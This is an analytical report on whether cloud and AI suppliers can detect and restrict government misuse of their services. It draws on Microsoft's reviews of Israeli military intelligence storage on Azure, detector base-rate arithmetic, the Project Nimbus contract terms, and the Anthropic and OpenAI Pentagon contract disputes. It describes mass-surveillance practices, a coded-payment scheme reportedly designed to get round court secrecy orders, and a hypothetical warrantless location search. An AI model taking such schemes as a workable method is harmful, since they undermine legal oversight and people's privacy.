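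Auditing a customer's use requires more than the text of every request. An officer's question about an intercepted message reads the same whether or not a court authorised the intercept, so the auditor also needs the legal documents and information about what the officer did with the answer, neither of which the supplier normally has.

### Why suppliers promise not to look

Cloud companies generally promise not to read what their customers store, for good commercial reasons. A hospital would not store patient files with a company that felt free to read them, and some customers compete with the cloud company. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith told Microsoft's employees in September 2025 that protecting privacy has "business value" because customers can then rely on the company's services.

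Smith wrote that Microsoft does not access customers' content "in this type of investigation", so his promise does not rule out access in other types. A company can also check content automatically without anyone reading it, as Amazon may do on Bedrock.

Encryption can make the promise harder to break. A customer can encrypt its files before uploading them and keep the key, and the cloud company then stores recordings that it could not play even if a court ordered it to. But software cannot transcribe an encrypted recording, so a transcription service has to decrypt the audio while it works, and the company could in principle copy it then. Some newer processors prevent this by locking the machine's owner out of the part of memory that holds the data.

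When services run on its own machines, the company still knows which account used which service, in which data centre, and for how many hours of audio, because it needs that information to send a bill.

On an air-gapped network, the supplier may know only how many racks it sold and which software went onto them. It depends on the customer for anything more. A developer can sometimes negotiate more visibility, as OpenAI did when it arranged to monitor its Pentagon deployment.

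Integrators also make it harder for a cloud provider to know how its services are used. If an integrator serves thirty agencies from one account, the provider sees a single large client whose usage goes up and down. The integrator knows far more about each agency, but the agencies are its paying customers, and their contracts may forbid it to share what it knows.

### The review that found no evidence

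Microsoft's work for the Israeli military is the best-documented case of a cloud company trying to find out what a secretive customer was doing. Early in 2025 the Guardian and two partner outlets reported that dozens of Israeli army units had bought cloud services from Microsoft. In February the Associated Press, citing internal company information, reported that the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI models in March 2024 was nearly 200 times its level shortly before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker 2025, *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*). By July 2024 the data the military kept on Microsoft's servers had doubled to more than 13.6 petabytes. The military also used transcription and translation heavily.

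An Israeli intelligence officer told the reporters that the army used Azure, Microsoft's cloud, partly to compile, transcribe and translate phone calls, texts and audio messages gathered through mass surveillance. Officers could then check the results against the army's own targeting systems. The military said that its analysts and senior officers examine each target independently, and that a person who knows Arabic is supposed to check translations. One intelligence officer had nevertheless seen targeting mistakes based on faulty machine translation from Arabic to Hebrew.

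The usage figures alone are much weaker evidence than the officer's account, because an army at war translates more of everything, including supply documents and letters from aid agencies. But a rise of nearly 200 times is a good reason to ask a customer questions. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel’s Access to Cloud and AI Products* reports that the AP found Microsoft's internal data also tied several Azure subscriptions to Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit.

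In May 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that a review by its own staff and an outside firm had found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza, or that the Israeli defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms. The reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. Fortune noted that Microsoft did not name the outside firm.

Microsoft acknowledged that it cannot see how customers use software on their own servers, or what happens on the Israeli government cloud that other companies supply, so its review covered neither. The larger problem was that, for the services it did cover, the review relied on employees' recollections and company documents to determine whether Microsoft's technology had harmed anyone. A supplier's invoices don't show whether a customer used a service in an air strike. The reviewers would probably have found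 "no evidence" of harm whether or not there had been any, so their finding should have offered little reassurance.

### An archive in the Netherlands

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published a joint investigation based on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from the company and Israeli intelligence. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, Yossi Sariel, then head of Unit 8200, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021 and won support for a customised, segregated area within Azure.

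Before using Azure, the unit had room on its own servers for the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects, but with Azure it could store those of millions of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Several Israeli sources described the aim as storing "a million calls an hour". The leaked documents suggested that by July 2025 Microsoft's Dutch servers held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though an unknown part of this belonged to other units.

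Three Israeli intelligence sources said that Unit 8200 had used the archive to plan lethal air strikes in Gaza, and that it often served as a basis for arrests in the West Bank. Several also insisted that the archive had saved Israeli lives by helping prevent attacks.

How much Microsoft knew is disputed. According to the investigation, Unit 8200 told the company it planned to move up to 70% of its data to Azure, including secret and top secret material, and engineers from both sides were in daily contact. One intelligence source said executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary were not supposed to learn exactly what the project was, "but you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". The unit had said its servers were full and the files were audio.

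Microsoft replied that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, that Nadella had attended the meeting for ten minutes, and that the company had never been aware of any surveillance of civilians. Both accounts could be largely true, since an engineer near Tel Aviv may have understood the project while a lawyer at headquarters had never heard of it. The project's secrecy made that more likely. Microsoft's engineers were told not to mention Unit 8200 by name, according to Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?*, which draws on the Guardian's reporting.

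### Invoices, emails and an outside tip

On 15 August, Microsoft announced a new review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with help from a technical consultancy. The company said its standard terms prohibit storing recordings from mass surveillance of civilians.

By then most of the evidence may have been gone. Sources told the Guardian that the intercepted calls, as much as 8,000 terabytes, appeared to have left the Netherlands within days of the article, according to CBS News' *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of some services after review*. Intelligence sources said that Unit 8200 planned to move them to Amazon Web Services, which supplies Israel under the Project Nimbus contract. That contract reportedly bars suspension of service. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered the Guardian's questions about the plan or replied to CBS News.

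Smith announced on 25 September that Microsoft had disabled some subscriptions and services for a unit of the defence ministry, including some cloud storage and AI. The review had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. The Israeli military had told +972 after publication that Microsoft did not store or process data for it, which is hard to reconcile with that finding.

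The investigators worked from financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and nobody at Microsoft or Covington had listened to a recording or read a transcript. Microsoft already had the same kinds of business records in May, when it found nothing, but it lacked a precise allegation until the journalists named the unit, the type of data and the country where it was stored. With those details, a reviewer can search the accounts for Dutch storage and the emails for the people who arranged it. Smith said the newspaper's sources had "information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

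Microsoft's business records were enough to justify switching services off once someone outside the company had told it where to look. The records could not show whose calls were in the archive or whether an officer had used a call to choose a target, and Microsoft has never said that it established either.

The decision left most of Microsoft's relationship with the Israeli military in place. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft would not answer when the AP asked how it would stop the military from moving the work to one of the military's hundreds of other Azure subscriptions. An Israeli security official said that the military's operations had suffered no damage.

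Rights groups wanted much more. Amnesty International (2025) asked Microsoft to investigate all its contracts, sales and transfers of surveillance and AI equipment to Israel. Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025) describes a joint letter in which six organisations urged the company to re-examine every contract with Israeli authorities, suspend any product or service it found had contributed to abuses, and end the relationship in those cases. They argued that UN principles Microsoft endorses require a supplier in a conflict to investigate more thoroughly than usual. But re-examining every contract would meet the same obstacle as the May review, because without a leak to show it where to look, Microsoft would again be relying on its own paperwork.

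### What Microsoft concluded in 2026

Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft's Israeli business, left in May 2026 along with several other executives. Ynet linked his departure to a further review, in which a team from abroad examined, among other things, how reliably the Israeli branch reported to headquarters. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, adds that Microsoft put the branch under its French management, a move that company sources had denied to Ynet.

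The final public account came on 4 June. In Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company reported that Covington had finished its work and that the factual findings were unchanged. It had given the Israeli ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms. It also promised five changes:

- a stricter review before it signs national security contracts
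- closer management of employees who hold security clearances in certain foreign countries
- periodic reviews of how its policies apply when a project or a political situation changes
- more guidance for employees on acceptable use
- a channel for reporting concerns, anonymously if the employee wishes

An employee with a security clearance from a foreign government may know things he cannot lawfully tell his employer. *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) cites sources who said the inquiry had looked at conflicting loyalties among staff in Tel Aviv after the October 2023 attack. Several of the employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in it or were reservists. IHRB concludes that the May 2025 review cleared Microsoft "partly because those who knew most told the least".

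All five changes are sensible because they would help Microsoft learn more from its own staff, which seems to be where the May review failed. But none would let the company see more of what happens inside a customer's account. Davies and Abraham also point out that Microsoft left the staff departures out of its summary.

### A hundred requests in ten million

Automatic screening might find misuse before the press reports it, but when misuse is rare, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a provider handles ten million requests a day, of which 100 are of concern, and its detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Each day it would flag 95 requests of concern and about 100,000 others.

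| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of concern | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Ordinary | 99,999 | 9,899,901 | 9,999,900 |
| All requests | 100,094 | 9,899,906 | 10,000,000 |

Only one alarm in about 1,050 is real. If each alarm takes two minutes to review, the provider needs 417 people working eight-hour days, and they will spend nearly all their time reading innocent customers' text, which the provider promised not to do. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only one ordinary request in about 105,000, less than a thousandth of its current false-alarm rate.

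The 95% figure is also generous, because it depends on a request of concern looking different from an ordinary one, as a request for help with a nerve agent does. A mass surveillance system records everyone, not only suspects, so most of what it transcribes is ordinary conversation, such as people arranging lifts. The larger the share of a population it covers, the more its transcripts resemble those of a telephone company's voicemail service, and a better detector would not change that resemblance.

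### What the account can add

Counting alarms by account makes misuse much easier to detect. Suppose the ten million requests come from 10,000 accounts that send 1,000 each, and two of these accounts each send 50 requests of concern. An innocent account produces about ten false alarms a day. Each of the other two produces about 57 alarms, of which 47.5 are real (95% of 50) and 9.5 are false (1% of 950). If the provider looks only at accounts with 30 or more alarms, it will almost certainly find both, and the chance that even one innocent account reaches 30 is well under 1%.

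In practice, false alarms are concentrated in certain accounts. A newspaper that translates war reports, or a law firm that defends murderers, will repeatedly set off the same detector. If 100 accounts are like this and the detector flags a tenth of their requests, each has 100 alarms and ranks above the two accounts that matter. The provider then has 102 accounts to check, which a small team could manage, and in most cases the customer's name explains the alarms.

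A customer can defeat this method by spreading its work across subscriptions. If the 50 requests come from 50 subscriptions, each subscription shows about eleven alarms instead of ten, and nobody would notice. The Israeli military had hundreds of subscriptions, so a provider has to add up the alarms from all of a customer's subscriptions. When an integrator sits between the provider and the customer, the provider may not know which customer the alarms belong to.

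Some account-level evidence doesn't involve content. A call centre and the ministry's intelligence directorate may both transcribe 1,000 hours of speech a day, but the call centre rarely needs a translation and probably deletes its recordings after some months. The directorate translates nearly everything and keeps it. The provider can see both differences in its usage records, at least if it does the transcription and translation itself. It also knows whether the customer asked for a segregated area or special engineering help. IHRB reports that the Guardian estimated Microsoft gave Israeli military intelligence units 19,000 hours of engineering support during the war, for $10 million. That is nine or ten people working full time for a year, and some of them presumably talked to the customer about what it was building.

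For Unit 8200, nearly all of these signs were present by 2024. A rule requiring Microsoft to question a military intelligence customer whose translation use rose tenfold would have applied long before the newspaper reports of 2025. The unit could have declined to answer, but Microsoft would then have had to make a knowing decision about what to make of that silence, which by its own account it never did.

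### Cloud companies as inspectors

Banks have to identify their customers, keep records of payments and report suspicious ones. Proposals for oversight by cloud companies would give them similar duties. These have included the Commerce Department's 2024 draft rule on foreign customers and the voluntary Cloud Security Act.

These duties work well for detecting the training of large models. A company that trains one has to run thousands of chips for weeks, and the provider can see that without reading the customer's data. A government body that translates telephone calls on a few dozen chips is much harder to notice.

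It also matters who receives the report. A bank reports a suspicious customer to the state, but a cloud company that suspects the state's own intelligence service would be reporting it to other parts of the same government, or to a foreign government that may be its ally. The Cloud Security Act concerns foreign adversaries, so it would not have helped with Israel and would not help with the Pentagon.

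A provider also has financial reasons not to question how a customer uses its services. In 2023 Microsoft expected its partnership with Unit 8200 to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, according to documents in the +972 investigation. A provider that asks questions risks losing the customer to one that doesn't, and the reported plan to move the archive to Amazon suggests how quickly that can happen. Making oversight compulsory for every large provider would remove some of this pressure, which is the best argument for doing so.

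European law already comes close to imposing such a duty. According to +972 Magazine, Israel's Justice Ministry noted in 2022 that France and Germany required companies to check their supply chains for human rights violations, and warned that courts there might order cloud suppliers to restrict services to Israel. Microsoft was most alarmed, according to IHRB, that the servers were in Europe, which exposed it to European regulators. However, the customer can respond by keeping its data in its own country, as Israel's Nimbus contract arranges.

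Requiring providers to read their customers' content would be a mistake. It would expose every hospital and law firm on the platform in order to monitor a few armies, which would be the first customers to leave. A cloud company can supply leads, but judging a customer's conduct is better left to those with a legal right to see the content, such as a court, a parliamentary committee or an inspector general.

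A provider could still help oversight bodies by keeping its usage records for several years and handing them over on request. If the ministry's directorate told a parliamentary committee that it transcribed 100 hours of intercepted speech a day, and the provider's records showed 1,000, the committee would know to ask about the difference. The provider could do this at little expense and without seeing any content. But it would work only in countries whose oversight bodies want to know, and it would not help people under surveillance by a foreign army whose parliament approves.

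### Whether the new audits reach government use

Two sets of outside audits are coming in the United States, and both will mainly examine models. On 29 September 2026, six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord calls for four layers of control (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). During training and deployment, companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its developer intends). An internal team should check that the monitoring works, an external auditor should assess it independently, and a board committee should oversee all of this.

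According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the signatories have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The accord is voluntary, and Trump described it as morally binding.

The risks that the accord names are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems in unintended ways. Although the word "deployment" could seem to cover government use, an auditor could find every control for those risks in order at a company whose model was ranking a whole city's telephone calls. If the model runs inside an integrator's application on a classified network, the developer may also have no records of that use to show the auditor.

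Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires annual independent audits from 1 January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement applies to "large frontier developers", which Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes as companies that train frontier models and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the auditor must get access to all necessary materials but has to follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules.

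She audits the developer's compliance with the act, which is about catastrophic risk. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* lists what that term excludes. It does not cover lawful activity of the federal government, so an auditor has no obvious reason to examine an American intelligence agency's lawful use of a model, however intrusive. The term also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. A developer could argue that this applies to a summariser built into an integrator's targeting system. The federal exclusion does not cover a foreign ministry's work, but ranking intercepted calls would probably not count as a catastrophic risk anyway.

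Similar audits may spread. DLA Piper mentions a discussion draft in Congress under which the federal government would license the auditing organisations, and a Virginia law that requires officials to study the idea. Licensed auditors could in principle include people with security clearances, who could inspect a deployment at a classified site. They would still need the customer's permission to examine how it used the system.

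Both schemes also apply to companies as model developers. SB 315 may well apply to a cloud company that trains its own frontier model, but the audit would cover that model, not the accounts of the company's military customers. Microsoft and Amazon, the Pentagon's two largest suppliers under JWCC, attended the White House event but did not sign the accord, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

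## Use restrictions in the contract, and who interprets them

Microsoft's standard terms prohibited storing recordings from mass surveillance of civilians, which gave the company grounds to cut off some of Unit 8200's services. Apparently nothing in its contracts with Israel prevented this. Under different terms, Microsoft might not have been able to act on the same evidence.

The effect of a use restriction depends on who defines the forbidden use, who decides whether it has happened, and what follows if it has. Under an ordinary acceptable use policy, the seller decides all three and can rewrite the policy. OpenAI's terms banned "military and warfare" uses until 2024, and Google dropped its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance in 2025, as The Intercept noted. Large government customers rarely accept such a policy unchanged. Israel replaced its suppliers' terms with its own. Anthropic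 asked the Pentagon for prohibitions that would apply even to lawful uses, and OpenAI agreed to limits that refer to existing law.

### Project Nimbus

In 2021 Google and Amazon signed a $1.2 billion contract, known as Project Nimbus, to supply cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government, including its security services and military. It runs for an initial seven years and can be extended. The officials who drafted it worried that foreign courts, employees or shareholders might push the companies to restrict Israel's use of their services, so they wrote the terms to prevent such restrictions.

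Some terms of the Project Nimbus contract are public. The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google's Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* quotes a 63-page overview from Israel's public contracting portal. The overview mentions "Adjusted Terms of Service", which Israel has never released and its Finance Ministry calls confidential. Most of what else is known about the terms comes from leaked Finance Ministry documents, including a final version of the contract. The Guardian obtained these and reported on them with +972 Magazine and Local Call in October 2025.

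| Reported term | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Only the adjusted terms apply to the cloud services | Published overview |
| Israel "may make any use of any service" in a supplier's catalogue | Published overview |
| No "permitted use" rules for other companies' software in the Nimbus marketplace | Contract document that The Intercept reviewed |
| Israel can change the contract unilaterally | Internal email from a Google lawyer, 2020 |
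| The companies may not suspend service, even if Israel breaks their terms of service | Leaked Finance Ministry documents |
| The companies must secretly warn Israel of foreign orders for its data | Leaked Finance Ministry documents |

The company gives the warning through a coded payment. Courts that order a cloud company to hand over a customer's data often forbid it to tell the customer. In that case, the company must pay Israel a four-digit sum in shekels within 24 hours of handing over the data. The sum is the dialling code of the country concerned, followed by zeros, so the company pays 1,000 shekels for an American order (+1) and 3,900 for an Italian one (+39). If the company thinks that even this would reveal too much, it pays 100,000 shekels, and Israel learns that a country has its data but not which one. Israeli officials noted that the arrangement "might collide" with US law.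 Former American prosecutors told the Guardian that it could break a court's secrecy order, although other experts thought it might comply with the letter of the law.

Amazon replied that it had no processes for getting around its confidentiality obligations, which is close to a denial. Google said it was false to imply that it had been involved in anything illegal, but declined to say which of Israel's demands it had accepted. Neither company answered when asked whether it had ever sent a coded payment. Israel's Finance Ministry called the suggestion that it forces companies to break the law "baseless", but confirmed that Amazon and Google have "stringent contractual obligations" to protect Israel's interests.

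Google has said repeatedly that the ministries using Nimbus agree to its terms of service and acceptable use policy. Its public cloud policy prohibits uses that can cause death or serious harm. When The Intercept asked about the adjusted terms, a spokesperson referred to "the Terms of Service and Acceptable Use Policy that govern it" and said nothing had changed. This answer is consistent with the published overview if the adjusted policy governs Nimbus. But Google's earlier statements linked to its public policies, and few readers would have guessed that a different version might apply.

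According to a Finance Ministry analysis, the Nimbus contract lets Israel use any service as long as it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the companies' technology. The copyright and resale limits protect the companies' business. Israel interprets its own law, so the contract gives a Palestinian whose calls are stored no protection beyond what Israeli law already provides.

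The bar on suspension would make it very expensive for a supplier to respond to misuse. Microsoft gave up some revenue when it disabled services over the archive in September 2025. If Amazon did the same over a similar archive, it would face a lawsuit and heavy financial penalties, even if Israel had plainly broken Amazon's published policy. Google's lawyer had warned in 2020 that the company would have "almost no ability to sue" for damages over breaches of the permitted uses. A large enough customer can make giving up control a condition of the sale, and Google's and Amazon's willingness to accept such conditions was reportedly one reason they won the contract over Microsoft.

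### The two exceptions Anthropic wanted

By January 2026, the usage policy for Anthropic's Pentagon work allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The previous autumn, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon had told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, which barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare.

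In emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei gave different reasons for the restrictions on surveillance and weapons. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that "existing law was not written to address". A government might lawfully hold records on millions of people that it could never have read without AI. Anthropic also thought Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. On weapons, Anthropic objected that Claude could not yet do the job reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. Better models might eventually resolve the objection about weapons, but they would strengthen the one about surveillance.

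Both prohibitions would have applied whether or not the use was legal. An office with a signed legal opinion, or even a court order, would still have broken the contract by using Claude to monitor a whole city.

The Pentagon objected mainly on grounds of authority. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but that the department had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over it. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later made the argument more broadly. He wrote in a post that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

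The government also feared losing a tool in the middle of an operation. Tillipman, the procurement lawyer, thinks the government later preferred OpenAI's terms partly because they removed that risk. The Pentagon could also have objected to the wording. "Mass" surveillance might mean monitoring a thousand people or ten million, and commanders would want to know which before they relied on the software. The Pentagon had already rejected one restriction in the JWCC cloud contract as too vague.

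Anthropic had less power than the word "veto" suggests. The court described the limits as purely contractual, because Anthropic could not enforce them technically and could not directly see how the Pentagon used its models. The special version of Claude for national security customers records a risk score for each request, but Anthropic cannot see the scores. The company could complain if it learned of a breach, and perhaps stop supplying the model. Stopping supply could still be serious if commanders depended on the model, although Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

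Hegseth gave Anthropic until five o'clock on 27 February to accept terms allowing "all lawful uses". Amodei refused, saying the company could not accept "in good conscience", and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The California court struck down one designation in August, but in September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld another, made under a different statute, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

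### How "any lawful use" reaches bundled AI

The Pentagon's demand became general policy in January, through the Department of War (2026) memorandum that also set the 30-day target for new models. Hegseth ordered officials to add standard "any lawful use" language to "any DoW contract through which AI services are procured" within 180 days. That made the deadline 8 July 2026, but no standard clause appears to have become public by early December.

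Read literally, the order applies to far more than contracts with AI developers. The Pentagon also buys AI through JWCC, its Palantir agreement and, once word processors include an AI assistant, its office software licences. All of these contracts could need the clause.

Adding the clause to existing contracts may be difficult. Hegseth can tell his officials what to ask for, but he cannot rewrite a signed agreement unless the agreement lets him. For example, a supplier might add an AI assistant to the Pentagon's email and word-processing software when the licence has three years left to run. Because this requires no new contract, nobody adds the clause, and the supplier's acceptable use policy continues to apply to the assistant. An intelligence officer who pastes in transcripts of intercepted calls might break that policy without anyone on either side having considered it.

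Officials could insist on the clause when the licence comes up for renewal, though the supplier may then have the stronger position. The Pentagon replaced Claude within months, but it would struggle to replace email for 3 million people over a disagreement about one feature. The supplier might well agree anyway to keep the business, but it could ask for something in return. AI that arrives as a free extra may therefore keep more of its seller's restrictions than a model the Pentagon buys separately.

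"Any lawful use" language would change less in JWCC, because the contract's addendum already overrides conflicting licence terms. The language would affect only specific restrictions that survived the first negotiation.

The Pentagon has turned another such order into contract language. According to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026), a memorandum of 20 October 2026 gave officials templates that they can tailor to each purchase, covering President Trump's rules on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in AI. If officials can also tailor the wording of "any lawful use", different suppliers may end up with different versions.

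### OpenAI's terms of February and March

OpenAI reached a deal for classified networks on the day Anthropic's deadline expired and published extracts from it the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The company described three red lines in more absolute terms than the contract uses: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" scores.

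OpenAI's contract allows the Pentagon to use the system for "all lawful purposes". Its weapons clause says the system may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the prohibition applies only when some other rule requires that control. But the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 lets senior officials approve weapons that attack without a human choosing the target, and the clause does not obviously forbid using OpenAI's model to direct one.

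OpenAI replies that its model runs only in the cloud, while a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon itself. Cloud-only operation rules out some designs, but a program in a distant data centre could still choose targets and send them to drones by radio, so the argument is weaker for drones with a reliable connection.

The February clause on surveillance required the handling of private information to comply with the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches, and with other intelligence laws and rules. It also barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. The word "unconstrained" is open to broad interpretation, since an agency that monitors a million people under a written procedure can say that the procedure is a constraint.

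After a public backlash, OpenAI and the Pentagon added language that OpenAI announced on 2 March. The new text, quoted in The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, begins "Consistent with applicable laws" and bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. A second sentence records the Pentagon's understanding that this prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the services without a new agreement. It is unclear whether the contract includes that assurance.

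Tillipman criticises the phrase "consistent with applicable laws" in OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon. It could mean either that the law supports the prohibition or that the prohibition extends only as far as the law does. She leans towards the second reading because the agreement's limits refer to laws and policies that the Pentagon itself interprets. Anthropic wanted explicit prohibitions and the power to enforce them. Under OpenAI's terms, the Pentagon is the first party to decide what the law allows, and often the only one at the time.

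Tillipman also criticizes the word "intentionally". Intelligence agencies distinguish between targeting a person and picking up other people's information along the way, which they call incidental collection. If an agency listens to a foreign businessman's phone calls, it will also hear any American he calls. It meant to collect the calls, but it can say that it did not intend to monitor the Americans. Tillipman warns that without a definition of domestic surveillance that covers such results, "intentionally" may "swallow the prohibition".

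In a well-known precedent from March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, whether the National Security Agency collected any data on millions of Americans. Clapper replied, "No, sir," and then, "Not wittingly." A few months later, Edward Snowden's disclosures showed that the agency did so routinely. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, told The Intercept he doubted that the Pentagon would consider it surveillance if a model compiled files on private citizens from government and commercial databases. Carson co-founded a political group partly funded by Anthropic, but critics with no such tie raised similar concerns.

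OpenAI believes its contract offers better guarantees than Anthropic's did, partly because it keeps control of its safety stack and has staff with security clearances working on the deployment. It could also end the contract if the government broke the terms. The company maintains that the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and never planned it, and that the contract makes this explicit.

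OpenAI also claims that the agreement applies the relevant laws and policies as they stood in early 2026, so a later change would not loosen its limits. The published extracts support this in one place, where they cite Directive 3000.09 with its date, 25 January 2023. If the Pentagon publishes a looser directive, OpenAI can argue that the testing requirements of the old one still apply. But their reference to "Department policy" on human control has no date. Tillipman notes that outsiders cannot assess how this provision works without the full agreement.

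The company's understanding of the law may also differ from the Pentagon's. Asked whether the contract would let the Pentagon analyse commercial data at scale, Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security, answered that the Pentagon had "no legal authority to do this". In fact, it had bought and analysed such data for years. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, said the two sides might understand the contract differently. Because the contract relies on the word "lawful", such a difference may become apparent only after the Pentagon has acted.

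A freedom-of-information lawsuit has not settled what the contract contains. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a Justice Department lawyer confirmed that one document from the lawsuit was the signed agreement, but withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI says the document was an early draft.

### What Google, xAI and the cloud companies accepted

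Less is known about the other suppliers. xAI reached an agreement for classified use in February 2026. On 28 April, The Information reported, citing one person familiar with the matter, that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful government purpose" (Reuters, *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports*, 2026). Tom's Hardware reported that the deal amended Google's existing contract. Google reportedly has no veto over how the Pentagon uses its AI (Android Authority, *Google is back in the defense business*, 2026).

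The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* reported that Google's deal does not include the restrictions Anthropic insisted on. Knowledge Hub Media's *The Pentagon’s New AI Deal with Google* (2026), a much weaker source, says the deal does include a statement that the technology isn't intended for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The two accounts are compatible, because a statement of intended use does not forbid other uses.

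Google's public position is that AI should not be used for mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It defended the deal as access to its commercial models on "industry-standard practices and terms", according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*. More than 560 employees had signed an open letter against classified military work. Google still turns down some projects. In February, after an internal ethics review, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled drone swarms. Google could refuse that project because its purpose was stated, whereas a contract for "any lawful government purpose" doesn't specify which projects it covers.

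On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX (which now owns xAI) and the start-up Reflection to deploy their AI on classified networks. It added Oracle a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The Pentagon said the technology would be for "lawful operational use", DW reported.

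Curry (2026) reports in *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push* that some of these companies supply models, while Amazon and Microsoft supply infrastructure. Agreeing to any lawful use may matter less for infrastructure, because Amazon can waive its own objections to how its servers are used but not those of another developer whose model runs on them.

Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Hegseth on 6 July that the Pentagon had given no details of the contracts beyond that phrase. She asked for the full text, whether all eight companies had accepted the same terms, and whether any of them got narrower language than the Pentagon had offered Anthropic (Warren, 2026). The last question matters because OpenAI says it asked the government to offer its terms to every AI company. If Google or xAI accepted fewer limits than OpenAI, they either turned down OpenAI's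 terms or were never offered them.

### Three billion location records

Phone apps collect their users' locations, and data brokers sell them. In 2021 The New York Times reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency had bought access to Americans' location data without a warrant. The Pentagon told Senator Ron Wyden that the agency's lawyers had approved.

Suppose a Pentagon security office buys one month of location data on 5 million phones in an American region. Each phone appears 20 times a day, for a total of 3 billion records. The records contain device numbers but no names. The office is looking for foreign spies, so it asks an AI system for every phone that spent time near both a naval base and a certain consulate. The system finds 600, uses their night-time locations to guess where the owners live, and ranks the phones by how suspicious their movements look. The office's lawyers advise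 that it needs no warrant because anyone could have bought the data.

Under terms like those of Nimbus, but with American law in place of Israeli law, the office can run the search because its own lawyers have decided that it is lawful. The supplier's view makes no difference. If the supplier switches the service off because it thinks the search violates its published policy, the supplier breaches the contract.

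Anthropic's prohibition would very probably forbid the search. Five million phones is "mass" on any sensible reading, and the lawyers' advice is irrelevant because the ban does not depend on whether the search is legal. The office could still argue that it merely filtered a database and put only 600 people under surveillance. A definition that counted everyone whose records the system analysed would rule out that argument. To enforce the ban, Anthropic would also have to find out about the search, and it could not see the Pentagon's requests.

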